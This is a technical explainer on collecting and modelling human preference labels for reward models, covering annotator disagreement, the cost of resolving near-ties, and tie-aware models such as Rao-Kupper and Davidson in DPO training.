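Under these rules, a zero can come only from a mix of "slightly better" votes in both directions, so it is a reasonable marker of a weak preference. The rules handle strong disagreement less well. Suppose three of five readers find the ornate opening much better and two find the plain one much better. The three closest grades are then identical, so the dataset records a unanimous, strong preference for the ornate opening. If only three readers judge the pair and split two to one with the same strength, the pair is dropped from the dataset.

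Filtering like this also makes agreement look higher than it was. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same rules for HelpSteer2-Preference and reported agreement before and after each step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.489 for the raw grades. Keeping the three closest grades and discarding widely spread ones raised it to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. The last two figures cover only the pairs and grades that remained, so they are weak evidence of how far readers agree on subjective writing.

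Different groups of annotators can also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one contractor mostly rated one response or the other "better", while the combined grades from a second contractor clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but the second also worked on different prompts, in languages other than English. Either way, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing in both groups.

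In *Command A* (2025), Cohere's annotators evaluate finished models on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Cohere counts a tie as half a win and merges slight and strong preferences, because using the full scale did not change the ranking of the models. It keeps the grades because they help annotators feel confident in their answers. Merging grades does little harm in a ranking based on hundreds of comparisons, but in training data it would erase the difference between a near-tie and a clear win. Llama 2's older scale had a different weakness, because its lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", combined a tiny preference with no preference.

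Slight preferences may be less stable than strong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". The researchers then left the slight preferences out of their reward model's data. With so few comparisons, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 22 points, so the retest alone cannot establish whether the difference is real.

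*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger dataset, HelpSteer3. It held out one annotator at a time, and the held-out annotator was more likely to agree with the others when they had graded the preference as stronger. The test included only pairs where the others agreed on the winner, which excludes most contested pairs.

Response time would be easier to collect, because software can record it without asking annotators anything. But *ResponseRank* (2025) found that it did not work as a measure of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. Agreement among the four annotators was more useful, but it requires paying four people to judge each pair.

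### How many readers to ask

One or two extra readers do little to settle a near-tie. If 56% of all readers prefer the ornate opening and each reader chooses independently, the chance that a majority of three picks it is

0.56³ + 3 × 0.56² × 0.44 ≈ 0.59

The chance rises slowly with more readers:

| Readers | Chance that the majority picks the ornate opening |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 61% |
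| 9 | 64% |
| 25 | 73% |

Three readers will also agree unanimously about 26% of the time, so a unanimous vote from a small panel is weak evidence of a clear preference. A small panel can still reveal that people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators chose different winners in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, even after excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Collecting only one label per pair would have hidden these disagreements.

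To establish which opening readers prefer, developers would need far more judgements. Lee gives a standard approximation:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the preference margin, z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For the ferry openings δ is 0.06, so n is 2.8² / (4 × 0.06²), or about 540 forced choices. Reaching 90% power would take 731. With the original 25 readers, the test had only about an 8% chance of detecting a preference of this size.

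In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), a study of text and speech, text readers took 79 seconds per comparison on average and earned $12 an hour. At that rate, collecting 540 judgements on a single pair of openings would take nearly 12 hours of reading and cost over $140. One judgement from each of three readers would cost about 80 cents.

Developers would rarely collect 540 judgements on one pair. If they want to know whether readers generally prefer ornate openings, they can spread those judgements over many pairs that differ in ornateness. The result is an average, which may conceal prompts where readers prefer plain writing. Lee also proves that when a preference is spread across many kinds of prompt, no method of directing judgements to particular prompts does much better than sampling prompts in proportion. Directing judgements helps only when most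 of the preference is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt.

The figure of 540 also assumes independent readers. Lee's correction for a single group of readers with correlation ρ is

n_corrected = n(1 − ρ) / (1 − nρ)

If readers' judgements have a correlation of 0.001, the ferry openings need about 1,170 readers instead of 540. With a correlation of 0.002, no number of readers is enough. Judgements from readers at one labelling company may be correlated if the readers share a background or a set of instructions.

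Panels of three to nine readers are still useful for measuring quality across a whole dataset. Broukhim and colleagues estimated the reliability of readers' ratings on a scale where scores closer to 1 mean that differences between readers matter less. For text, a single reader's rating scored 0.24 and the average of about nine readers' ratings scored 0.74, just short of the usual standard for good reliability. Three or four readers gave moderate reliability. The ratings were of ordinary chatbot conversations, and many of the responses were easy to tell apart. A panel of nine can therefore rank most responses in a dataset but still pick the less popular ferry opening 36% of the time.

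Broukhim and colleagues suggest using AI ratings to decide how many people should read each pair of responses. When the AI gave two responses very different ratings, one reader's rating matched the whole panel's choice 76–78% of the time. When the AI ratings were close, agreement fell to 49–52%. Their policy assigns two readers to pairs with very different AI ratings and three to pairs with close ones. This saves money on the easy pairs, but three readers are far too few to resolve a near-tie.

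### Separate questions and the effect of presentation

Readers can also rate each text on its own or answer questions about particular qualities. If most readers say that the ornate opening has more atmosphere and the plain one has a stronger character, an evenly split overall vote probably means that these strengths offset each other. If readers see no difference in any quality, they may find the texts nearly indistinguishable.

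Ratings cannot replace direct comparisons, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record many of the differences that readers notice when they see two responses side by side. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then chose between the two. They still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

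Asking for both ratings and a preference takes longer. *SAM Audio* (2025), a paper on a sound-separation model, reports that rating two outputs side by side took about two minutes, versus one for a simple comparison. Adding a final preference question improved agreement and widened the average difference between ratings by about 0.15 points. The paper presents this as greater sensitivity to near-ties, but annotators who have to name a winner may also adjust their ratings to match, which would widen the difference without revealing anything new. Ratings also still depended on context, since an output scored lower when shown beside a better one.

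Whether people read or hear a response also affects how they judge it. Broukhim and colleagues randomly assigned 94 people to read or listen to the same responses from 100 chatbot conversations. Participants rated each response from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then named a winner or a tie. When readers named a winner, their two ratings differed by 41.7 points on average, compared with 27.9 for listeners. The researchers conclude that people need a larger difference to name a winner in text than in speech.

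The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The average difference on decisive pairs does not measure the smallest difference that would prompt a decision, and it would also grow if reading made the responses seem further apart. If readers needed a larger difference to decide, some of their ties should have had larger differences, but tied responses differed by only 3.3 points in text and 3.9 in speech. The voice also mattered, and the most expressive one closed about 61% of the gap between speech and text.

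Under either explanation, a rule that turns small rating differences into ties would classify speech and text differently. Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off separately for each medium, or keeping the original ratings. Readers and listeners favoured the same response in only 53 of the 100 conversations, so written comparisons of poems or jokes meant for performance may not identify the version listeners would prefer.

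## Separating careless labels from real differences of taste

The 14 to 11 vote on the ferry openings could reflect indifference or two groups with opposite tastes, as described earlier. Some readers may also have clicked without reading, or an unclear prompt may have led some to judge the openings as literary fiction and others as the start of a children's story.

How developers should treat disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. They can discard careless votes and replace them. If the prompt was unclear, they need to rewrite it and ask again, since more votes on the old wording would only repeat the confusion. If annotators have no preference, their votes still provide information about the texts, and the accurate label is a tie. If annotators fall into two groups with different tastes, developers have to keep both sets of votes and decide whether the model should follow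 the majority, adapt to each reader or write in both styles.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort preference labels in a similar way. They recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but must give one. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, carry some information. Someone who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Measurement artifacts call for a better question or better screening, while genuine preferences can go into training. However, excluding every non-attitude would discard information about near-ties. A reader who finds two jokes equally funny has no preference to report, but their indifference is evidence that the jokes deserve similar scores.

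### Repeating a comparison with the order swapped

Asking the same reader again helps to separate wavering from firm taste. Suppose all 25 readers waver, and each chooses the ornate opening with probability 0.56 on any given day. The chance that a reader gives the same answer twice is

0.56² + 0.44² ≈ 0.51

so only about 13 of the 25 would repeat their choice. If the readers formed two firm camps, all 25 would. For a mixture in which a fraction c of readers choose at random and the rest have firm tastes, the expected repeat rate is 1 − c/2. A rate of 80% would then suggest that 40% of readers were choosing at random. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the overall rate was 68%, but readers could also switch to "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat.

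Developers who show a reader the same pair twice should swap the order of the texts the second time and record each text's position. If the order stays the same, a reader who settles hard choices by picking the left-hand text will give the same answer twice and appear to have a firm taste. If the order is swapped, this reader will pick the other text. Randomising the order across readers keeps the habit from favouring one text on average, but it leaves the arbitrary votes in the data.

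Carelessness and honest indifference can still look alike, so the check also needs the obvious-winner pair described earlier:

| Reader | Repeat with the order swapped | Pair with an obvious winner |
|---|---|---|
| Has a firm taste | Same text | Correct |
| Is indifferent and picks at random | Same text about half the time | Correct |
| Is indifferent and picks the left-hand text | Other text | Correct |
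| Clicks at random without reading | Same text about half the time | Correct about half the time |
| Has a firm taste but misunderstands the prompt | Same text | Usually correct |

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that labelling errors often vary with an item's difficulty. A reader may judge easy pairs carefully but give up on close ones, and a test that uses pairs with an obvious winner would miss this.

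Annotators can also change their answers because they have cleared up a misunderstanding. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were and agreed little on a subset of 250 texts. When two of them scored the subset again, their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. They may have come to understand the scale in the same way. If so, discarding them as inconsistent would have been a mistake.

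In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same annotator scored identical answers to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to measurement artifacts and one to a genuine but unsettled view. They selected only inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't apply to ratings in general. They also relied heavily on content to classify the cases. For example, they counted unstable ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes, though carelessness could have produced the same scores.

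Removing inconsistent annotators can change the majority's judgment as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this effect could come from how consistency is measured, since anyone who gives every prompt the maximum score is perfectly consistent. Similarly, a reader who always chooses the longer story will pass every repeat and swap test. Consistency shows that something stable determines the choice, but it could be a spurious feature. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether such filtering produces better reward models is still an open question.

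### Reasons, confidence and patterns across many pairs

Readers who interpret a prompt differently can each label consistently, so developers have to ask for reasons to detect the difference. If one reader writes "too difficult for a six-year-old" and another writes "beautiful imagery", the developer knows that the prompt didn't specify an audience. Asking readers how confident they are adds information that a preference scale doesn't capture, since a reader can be certain that one opening is only slightly better.

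The reasons raters give are less reliable as evidence of what decided their choice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that raters reward features other than those they are supposed to judge. For instance, they overestimate the factual accuracy of assertive answers. A reader may choose a story for its fluent style and sincerely give its characters as the reason.

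With enough judgements per person, researchers can look for stable differences in taste without relying on readers' explanations. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven readers each judged the same 60 pairs of short stories, with one story in each pair from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning and the other from a model without that training. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 36.7%. If both had chosen at random, each rate would have had a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The 43-point difference is far too large to be explained by chance, even after accounting for the fact that these were the two most extreme readers.

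The study also fitted a separate model for each reader, predicting overall preference from their answers about authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion and narrative complexity. Some readers relied more on engagement and authenticity, while others gave weight to many qualities. For six of the seven readers, answers about at least one quality agreed well with the overall choice (κ between 0.47 and 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence of stable taste, because readers answered all six questions about a pair on the same page. Someone who chose a favourite arbitrarily and then filled in the other answers to match would also appear consistent.

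*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) applied a similar method to more readers. It trained a classifier for each person on measurable features of the texts, then grouped people by the features that best predicted their choices. One group was mostly general readers and the other mostly critics and experts, although the method did not use information about their backgrounds. However, the two kinds of reader came from different datasets, so differences between the texts they judged may have contributed to the grouping.

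### Ten sources of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* examines the texts for what annotators could have disagreed about. It uses individual judgements from two datasets of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie or rate one response slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each response on a scale of 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and larger differences as significant.

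Annotators diverged on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs under the rule that gave the earlier 39% figure for MultiPref, which requires at least one significant preference. They had significant preferences in both directions on 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs. These are the clearest candidates for contested pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out high-disagreement samples, so its users could not have studied them.

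The researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes in four classes. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
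| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise faulty output | 14% | 24% |

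Most of the creative-writing cases fall under aesthetic taste, such as the choice between two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". The errors in the last row are faults in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another may miss or forgive. *Diverging Preferences* concludes that simple noise is a poor description of the disagreements, because factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them.

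The evidence for this conclusion is indirect because the researchers inferred causes from the texts, without asking annotators for their reasons or repeating the comparisons. Most pairs of chatbot answers differ in length or format, so a plausible cause would be easy to find even if an annotator had clicked at random. Classifying a sample of pairs on which annotators agreed would have shown how common these differences are without disagreement. The table is more useful as a list of what to investigate than as a measure of how much disagreement is genuine. It also provides little evidence about indifference, because the selection rule excluded pairs with only ties and slight preferences.

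### Predicting a distribution of judgements

A standard reward model has no separate way to represent disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* trained one to predict the combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. The average difference between the rewards it gave the two responses in a pair was 1.57 when annotators clearly shared a preference, 0.86 when most called the responses equal, and 1.34 when annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. The model therefore treated disagreement more like a clear preference than like a tie.

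The proposed alternative predicts a normal distribution for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two responses then has

mean μ_A − μ_B, and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators' tendency to judge similar texts alike. During training, the researchers set it in proportion to the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference from −0.5 to 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the distributions until the probabilities of these outcomes match the annotators' answers as closely as possible.

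For the ferry openings, suppose the average difference is zero. The spread then determines what kind of near-tie the model predicts:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference either way | Significant preference either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

A model with only one score per response would assign both cases a gap of zero. The grades and ties are needed to estimate the average difference and the spread separately, because plain wins and losses determine only their ratio. For example, a 56% win rate fits an average difference of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits an average difference of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 3.

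The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the model found divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Random guessing scores 0.5, and standard Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The new model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while predicting individual preferences about as accurately as the standard models. Another version, which predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. An older method that learned means and variances from wins and losses alone was worse at both tasks.

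These scores are a real improvement but too low for automatic filtering, since the models would still misrank more than a third of such comparisons. The models' strongest signals may also have little to do with literary taste. Of the 50 prompts that the score-predicting version rated most divisive in WildBench, a collection of real user requests, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear.

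A normal distribution also has only one peak, but ratings from two camps of readers may have two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible distribution, which matched human ratings in the HelpSteer2 disagreement data better than single predictions or simple overall distributions. Its predictions had several peaks more often where people disagreed more strongly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also trains models to predict a mean and standard deviation, using vote shares from four datasets. Careless votes widen the distributions these models predict just as opposing tastes do. The models can't separate the two, so developers still need to check how careful their readers are before training.

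### How far readers agree about stories

Published agreement rates for fiction range from near chance to fairly high. In the November 2026 study of psychological depth, Krippendorff's α, where 0 means chance agreement, averaged 0.070 across six questions. It was highest for empathy, at 0.186, and only 0.038 for overall preference.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained a small story-writing model, using a frozen copy of the original to compare its outputs on a growing list of criteria. Three professionals with creative writing experience then compared 500 pairs of stories, each with one from the trained model and one from the original. The raters preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time and agreed unanimously on 70.8% of pairs. Fleiss' κ, a similar measure for several raters, was 0.548.

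The two results are easier to compare as vote splits. If every pair had a winner with share q, two randomly chosen readers would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives the last column:

| Study | Readers | Agreement between two readers | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | 7 students | 51.9% | 60–40 |
| Motwani and colleagues | 3 professionals | 80.5% | 89–11 |

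The 80.5% agreement follows from the rate of unanimity, because when three readers split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees. The trained model's overall advantage does not explain such high agreement. If every comparison had split 70.5 to 29.5, two readers would have agreed only 58% of the time. The professionals must also have agreed about many of the comparisons that the trained model lost.

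The gap most likely comes from differences between the texts. The students compared GPT-5's stories with GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's with DeepSeek-V3's, and all four models write fluently. The professionals compared stories from a 4-billion-parameter model and an improved version of it, and some faults were easy to see. In one published example, the original model's story about a first date repeats a passage about banned game cards almost word for word. Many prompts also set detailed requirements, so readers could agree when a story failed to meet them.

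An older study using the same psychological-depth questions supports this explanation. It included human stories and many weaker models, and its average ratings had a reliability of 0.60, compared with about 0.27 for averages of five readers in the newer study. Averaging makes ratings more reliable according to the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k readers = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of one reader. If both figures describe five-reader averages, one reader's reliability fell from about 0.23 to 0.07. The readers had changed too, so the texts may not account for the whole drop.

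The same formula helps reconcile these results with a long-standing finding in psychology that experts agree well about creative work. Motwani and colleagues cite Baer and McKool's *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (2014), which describes the consensual assessment technique. In this technique, experts independently rate a set of works relative to one another, without a shared definition of creativity. Researchers usually report the reliability of the panel's average rating, which would be 0.81 for ten experts with an individual reliability of only 0.3. The sets also often contain works of very different quality. Experts can therefore agree well on a whole set even if their choices between its two best poems are nearly random.

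The wording of the questions probably matters less. In the student study, agreement ranged from 0.018 to 0.186 depending on the question, far below 0.548. The readers may matter more, since the professionals could have shared standards that the students lacked. Testing this would require both groups to judge both sets of stories.

### Choices that readers cannot explain

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. It reviews work reporting that experts in many fields agree without being able to state their criteria. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including fiction and humour. The judgements are records of what people rewarded, such as upvotes, prizes and publication decisions, so nobody had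 to compare texts for the study.

Spangher and colleagues divide preference into four parts:

preference = verifiable + articulable + tacit + remainder

A program can check the verifiable part, such as whether a story follows a required form. A language model can judge the articulable part from a written criterion, such as whether the story's rhythm holds when read aloud. The tacit part is shared preference that the criteria miss but a model can learn from examples. The remainder contains noise and personal taste.

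To estimate these parts, the researchers generated large sets of criteria automatically, then trained a criteria model on the resulting scores and a full model on both the scores and the texts. For upvotes on stories in the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the criteria model's AUROC rose from 0.607 with eight criteria to 0.665 with 144, close to an estimated ceiling of 0.668. The full model reached 0.792. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the criteria captured 57% of the predictable preference. Controlling for features unrelated to quality lowered the full model's AUROC towards an estimated 0.73, still above the criteria model's ceiling.

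The unexplained share varied widely. Criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes on jokes and all of it in expert selections of the best stories. Across 28 tasks, the unexplained share tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement (correlation of 0.46). Two people who examined texts with large gaps often noticed clear writing, a twist or an original idea. They could name these qualities but found them hard to define further.

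No model can predict truly random votes on new texts, so the full model's extra accuracy means that some choices that the criteria don't explain follow a shared pattern. When the two models picked different stories for the same prompt, the readers' favourite was 1.5 times as likely to be the full model's choice as the other model's. A developer who deleted every label that contradicted a written rubric would therefore delete some real preferences.

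But predictability alone does not show that a pattern reflects taste. Upvotes also depend on how many people see a story, and a pattern caused by a spurious feature that the researchers failed to remove would be just as predictable. Spangher and colleagues tested many alternative explanations but do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge directly. They also cannot separate noise from personal taste in the story choices that neither model predicts, because only their academic peer review data contained judgements from identifiable individuals. Such a choice could be a careless click or a lasting preference that few others share, and finding out would require asking the same reader again.

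## Dropping ties or giving them their own probability

The ties that remain after developers remove careless votes come from readers who considered both texts and preferred neither. The logistic loss cannot use these ties because it requires a winner. Developers can leave the tied pairs out of training or replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that includes ties as a third outcome.

### Discarding ties

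Developers often leave ties out of training data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* cites Llama 3, whose developers trained with DPO only on pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar responses. Qwen2's developers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the ones a reward model ranked highest and lowest. Removing near-tied pairs keeps arbitrary labels from pushing the two responses' scores apart.

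Experiments in the same paper support the practice. A translation model wrote 32 translations of each source sentence, and BLEURT, a metric that compares translations with a human reference, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the slightly higher-scoring one counted as the winner. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post as tied. In all three tasks, DPO gave the best results with only clear pairs, and adding the tied pairs lowered quality at nearly every distance from the starting model.

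The drawback of dropping ties is that the model never learns that the two texts are equal. Without a label, nothing limits the gap between their scores, which then depends on what the model learns from other pairs. If ornate openings win many of the clear pairs, the model may strongly prefer the ornate ferry opening without having been trained on that comparison.

In the translation experiments, these inferred gaps averaged 0.7 on new tied pairs, with a standard deviation of 13.2, for the model trained only on clear pairs at β = 0.1. A gap of 13 means near certainty that one translation is better, yet BLEURT rated these translations almost equal. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training reduced the standard deviation to 4.8.

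### Discarding difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, discard pairs that are hard for models to learn, whether or not they were labelled as ties. They split UltraFeedback into random halves three times and train a model with DPO on each half. They then compute each model's loss on the half it was not trained on, which gives every pair three scores, and average them. A high average loss means that models trained on other pairs tend to favour the rejected response. They train the final model on the half of the dataset with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest.

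On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% with this method. Llama-3-8B's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. The method tends to produce longer answers, but win rates corrected for length also rose, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama.

These results are only indirect evidence about near-ties, because difficult pairs were not necessarily close in quality. Gao and colleagues measured the score gap between the two responses in each pair, using a reward model and GPT-4, and found that the gaps for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. They also reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. This didn't help, and they conclude that mislabelling is not the main cause of the difficulty. However, the test cannot rule out near-ties, because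 if the original labels were random, the reversed labels would be random too.

When difficult pairs were dropped, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A larger model could not learn more from random labels, so at least some of the difficult pairs probably record real preferences that the smaller model missed. In fiction, discarding them could remove subtle distinctions. Dropping difficult pairs also lowered Mistral-7B's score on a maths benchmark from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5%, partly because its answers no longer followed the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%.

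Filtering by loss could also exaggerate a majority taste. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in how ornate the texts are, and annotators preferred the ornate text in 56 of them. Models trained on random halves would mostly learn to prefer ornate text, so the 44 pairs where annotators chose the plain text would have higher loss. In the 50 pairs with the lowest loss, the ornate text would then always be the preferred one. Real pairs differ in many ways, which would weaken the effect, but the filter would still remove minority labels more often than majority ones.

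### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties long before language models existed. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 version assumes that readers cannot detect very small differences. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reader can be thought of as perceiving the gap Δ plus random noise, and choosing A if the total is above zero. Rao and Kupper add a threshold α. The reader chooses A only if the total is above α, chooses B only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie. With logistic noise,

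P(A) = σ(Δ − α)

P(B) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

Papers often report the threshold as θ = e^α. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry.

Roger Davidson's 1970 model starts from two requirements. The odds of a win for A over a win for B must equal e^Δ, as in Bradley-Terry, however common ties are. The chance of a tie must also be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

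P(tie) = κ × √(P(A) × P(B))

The three probabilities have to sum to one, which gives

P(A) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + 1 + κe^(Δ/2))

Each model has two adjustable numbers, the gap and the tie parameter, so it can match the ferry readers' votes exactly: eight for the ornate opening, six for the plain one and eleven with no preference.

For Davidson, e^Δ is 8/6, so Δ is 0.29, and κ is 11/√(8 × 6), or 1.59. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* writes 2ν in place of κ, so its parameter would be 0.79. For Rao-Kupper, the shares of 32% and 24% give

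Δ − α = ln(0.32/0.68) = −0.75

−Δ − α = ln(0.24/0.76) = −1.15

Solving the two equations gives a gap of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.95, so θ is 2.59.

The table compares these results with two simpler treatments. The last column applies the formula for optimisation to a model that starts out writing both openings equally often.

| Treatment of the eleven ties | Gap | Tie parameter | Ornate share after optimisation at β = 0.1 |
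|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.29 | None | 95% |
| Davidson | 0.29 | κ = 1.59 | 95% |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.20 | θ = 2.59 | 88% |
| Count each as half a vote for both | 0.16 | None | 83% |

The gaps differ because the models treat ties differently. Suppose 86 readers had abstained instead of eleven, while eight and six still chose each side. Davidson's gap would still be 0.29, since it depends only on the ratio of wins. The half-vote gap would fall to 0.04, because almost all the votes would be evenly divided. Rao-Kupper's would fall to 0.15, because with so many ties its threshold lies far out in the tail of the noise distribution, where a smaller gap produces odds of eight to six.

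Both models fit a single pair perfectly, so one pair is not enough to tell which is right. The eight-to-six split also doesn't establish that the gap is above zero, because a fair coin tossed 14 times gives a split at least that uneven about 79% of the time. Adding a tie outcome therefore does not prevent a model from fitting an accidental leaning in the remaining votes.

### How a tie acts during training

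In the Rao-Kupper model, the chance of a tie is (θ² − 1) × P(A) × P(B), where P(A) and P(B) are the chances that A and B win. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so with θ fixed, one tie has the same effect on the gap between their scores as a win for A plus a win for B. Davidson's model uses the square root of P(A) × P(B) instead, so a tie acts as half a win for each.

The next table shows how strongly one label widens or narrows the gap when A is ahead. It uses the settings from *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (θ = 3 and κ = 2), which are based on the assumption that equally good texts tie half the time. Positive numbers mean the label widens the gap, and negative numbers mean it narrows the gap.

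| Gap in favour of A | A wins, Bradley-Terry | A wins, Davidson | A wins, Rao-Kupper | Tie, Davidson | Tie, Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.38 | +0.52 | −0.12 | −0.37 |
| 3 | +0.05 | +0.18 | +0.13 | −0.32 | −0.85 |

A tied pair has no effect while the gap between its two texts is zero. In DPO, every gap starts at zero because the model in training is identical to the starting model, so a tie matters only after training on other pairs has opened one. Training on the tie then shrinks that gap, which is also why ties are useful for suppressing spurious features.

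For most wins, both models push rewards apart more strongly than Bradley-Terry does, so they help with near-ties only if the dataset records ties. If readers had to pick a winner, the Rao-Kupper loss is −log σ(Δ − α) for every pair, which pushes rewards further apart even for texts that readers found equal.

### What forced choices do to the measured gap

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that ignoring ties distorts the measured strength of preference. They assume that readers follow the Rao-Kupper model, which they call Bradley-Terry with ties, and that readers who would have declared a tie choose at random when forced. A's share of the votes is then P(A) + ½P(tie). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind learns

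Δ_learned = Δ + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))]

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learned gap is too small. For the ferry openings, a true gap of 0.20 is learned as 0.16, the same as when each tie counts as half a vote. The error grows with the true gap but never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²)/2θ], which is 0.40 for θ = 2.59.

Liu and colleagues propose calculating this error during training and subtracting it from the gap inside the loss. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant answers, this correction with θ = 5 raised a small model's accuracy on new pairs from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decisive comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2.

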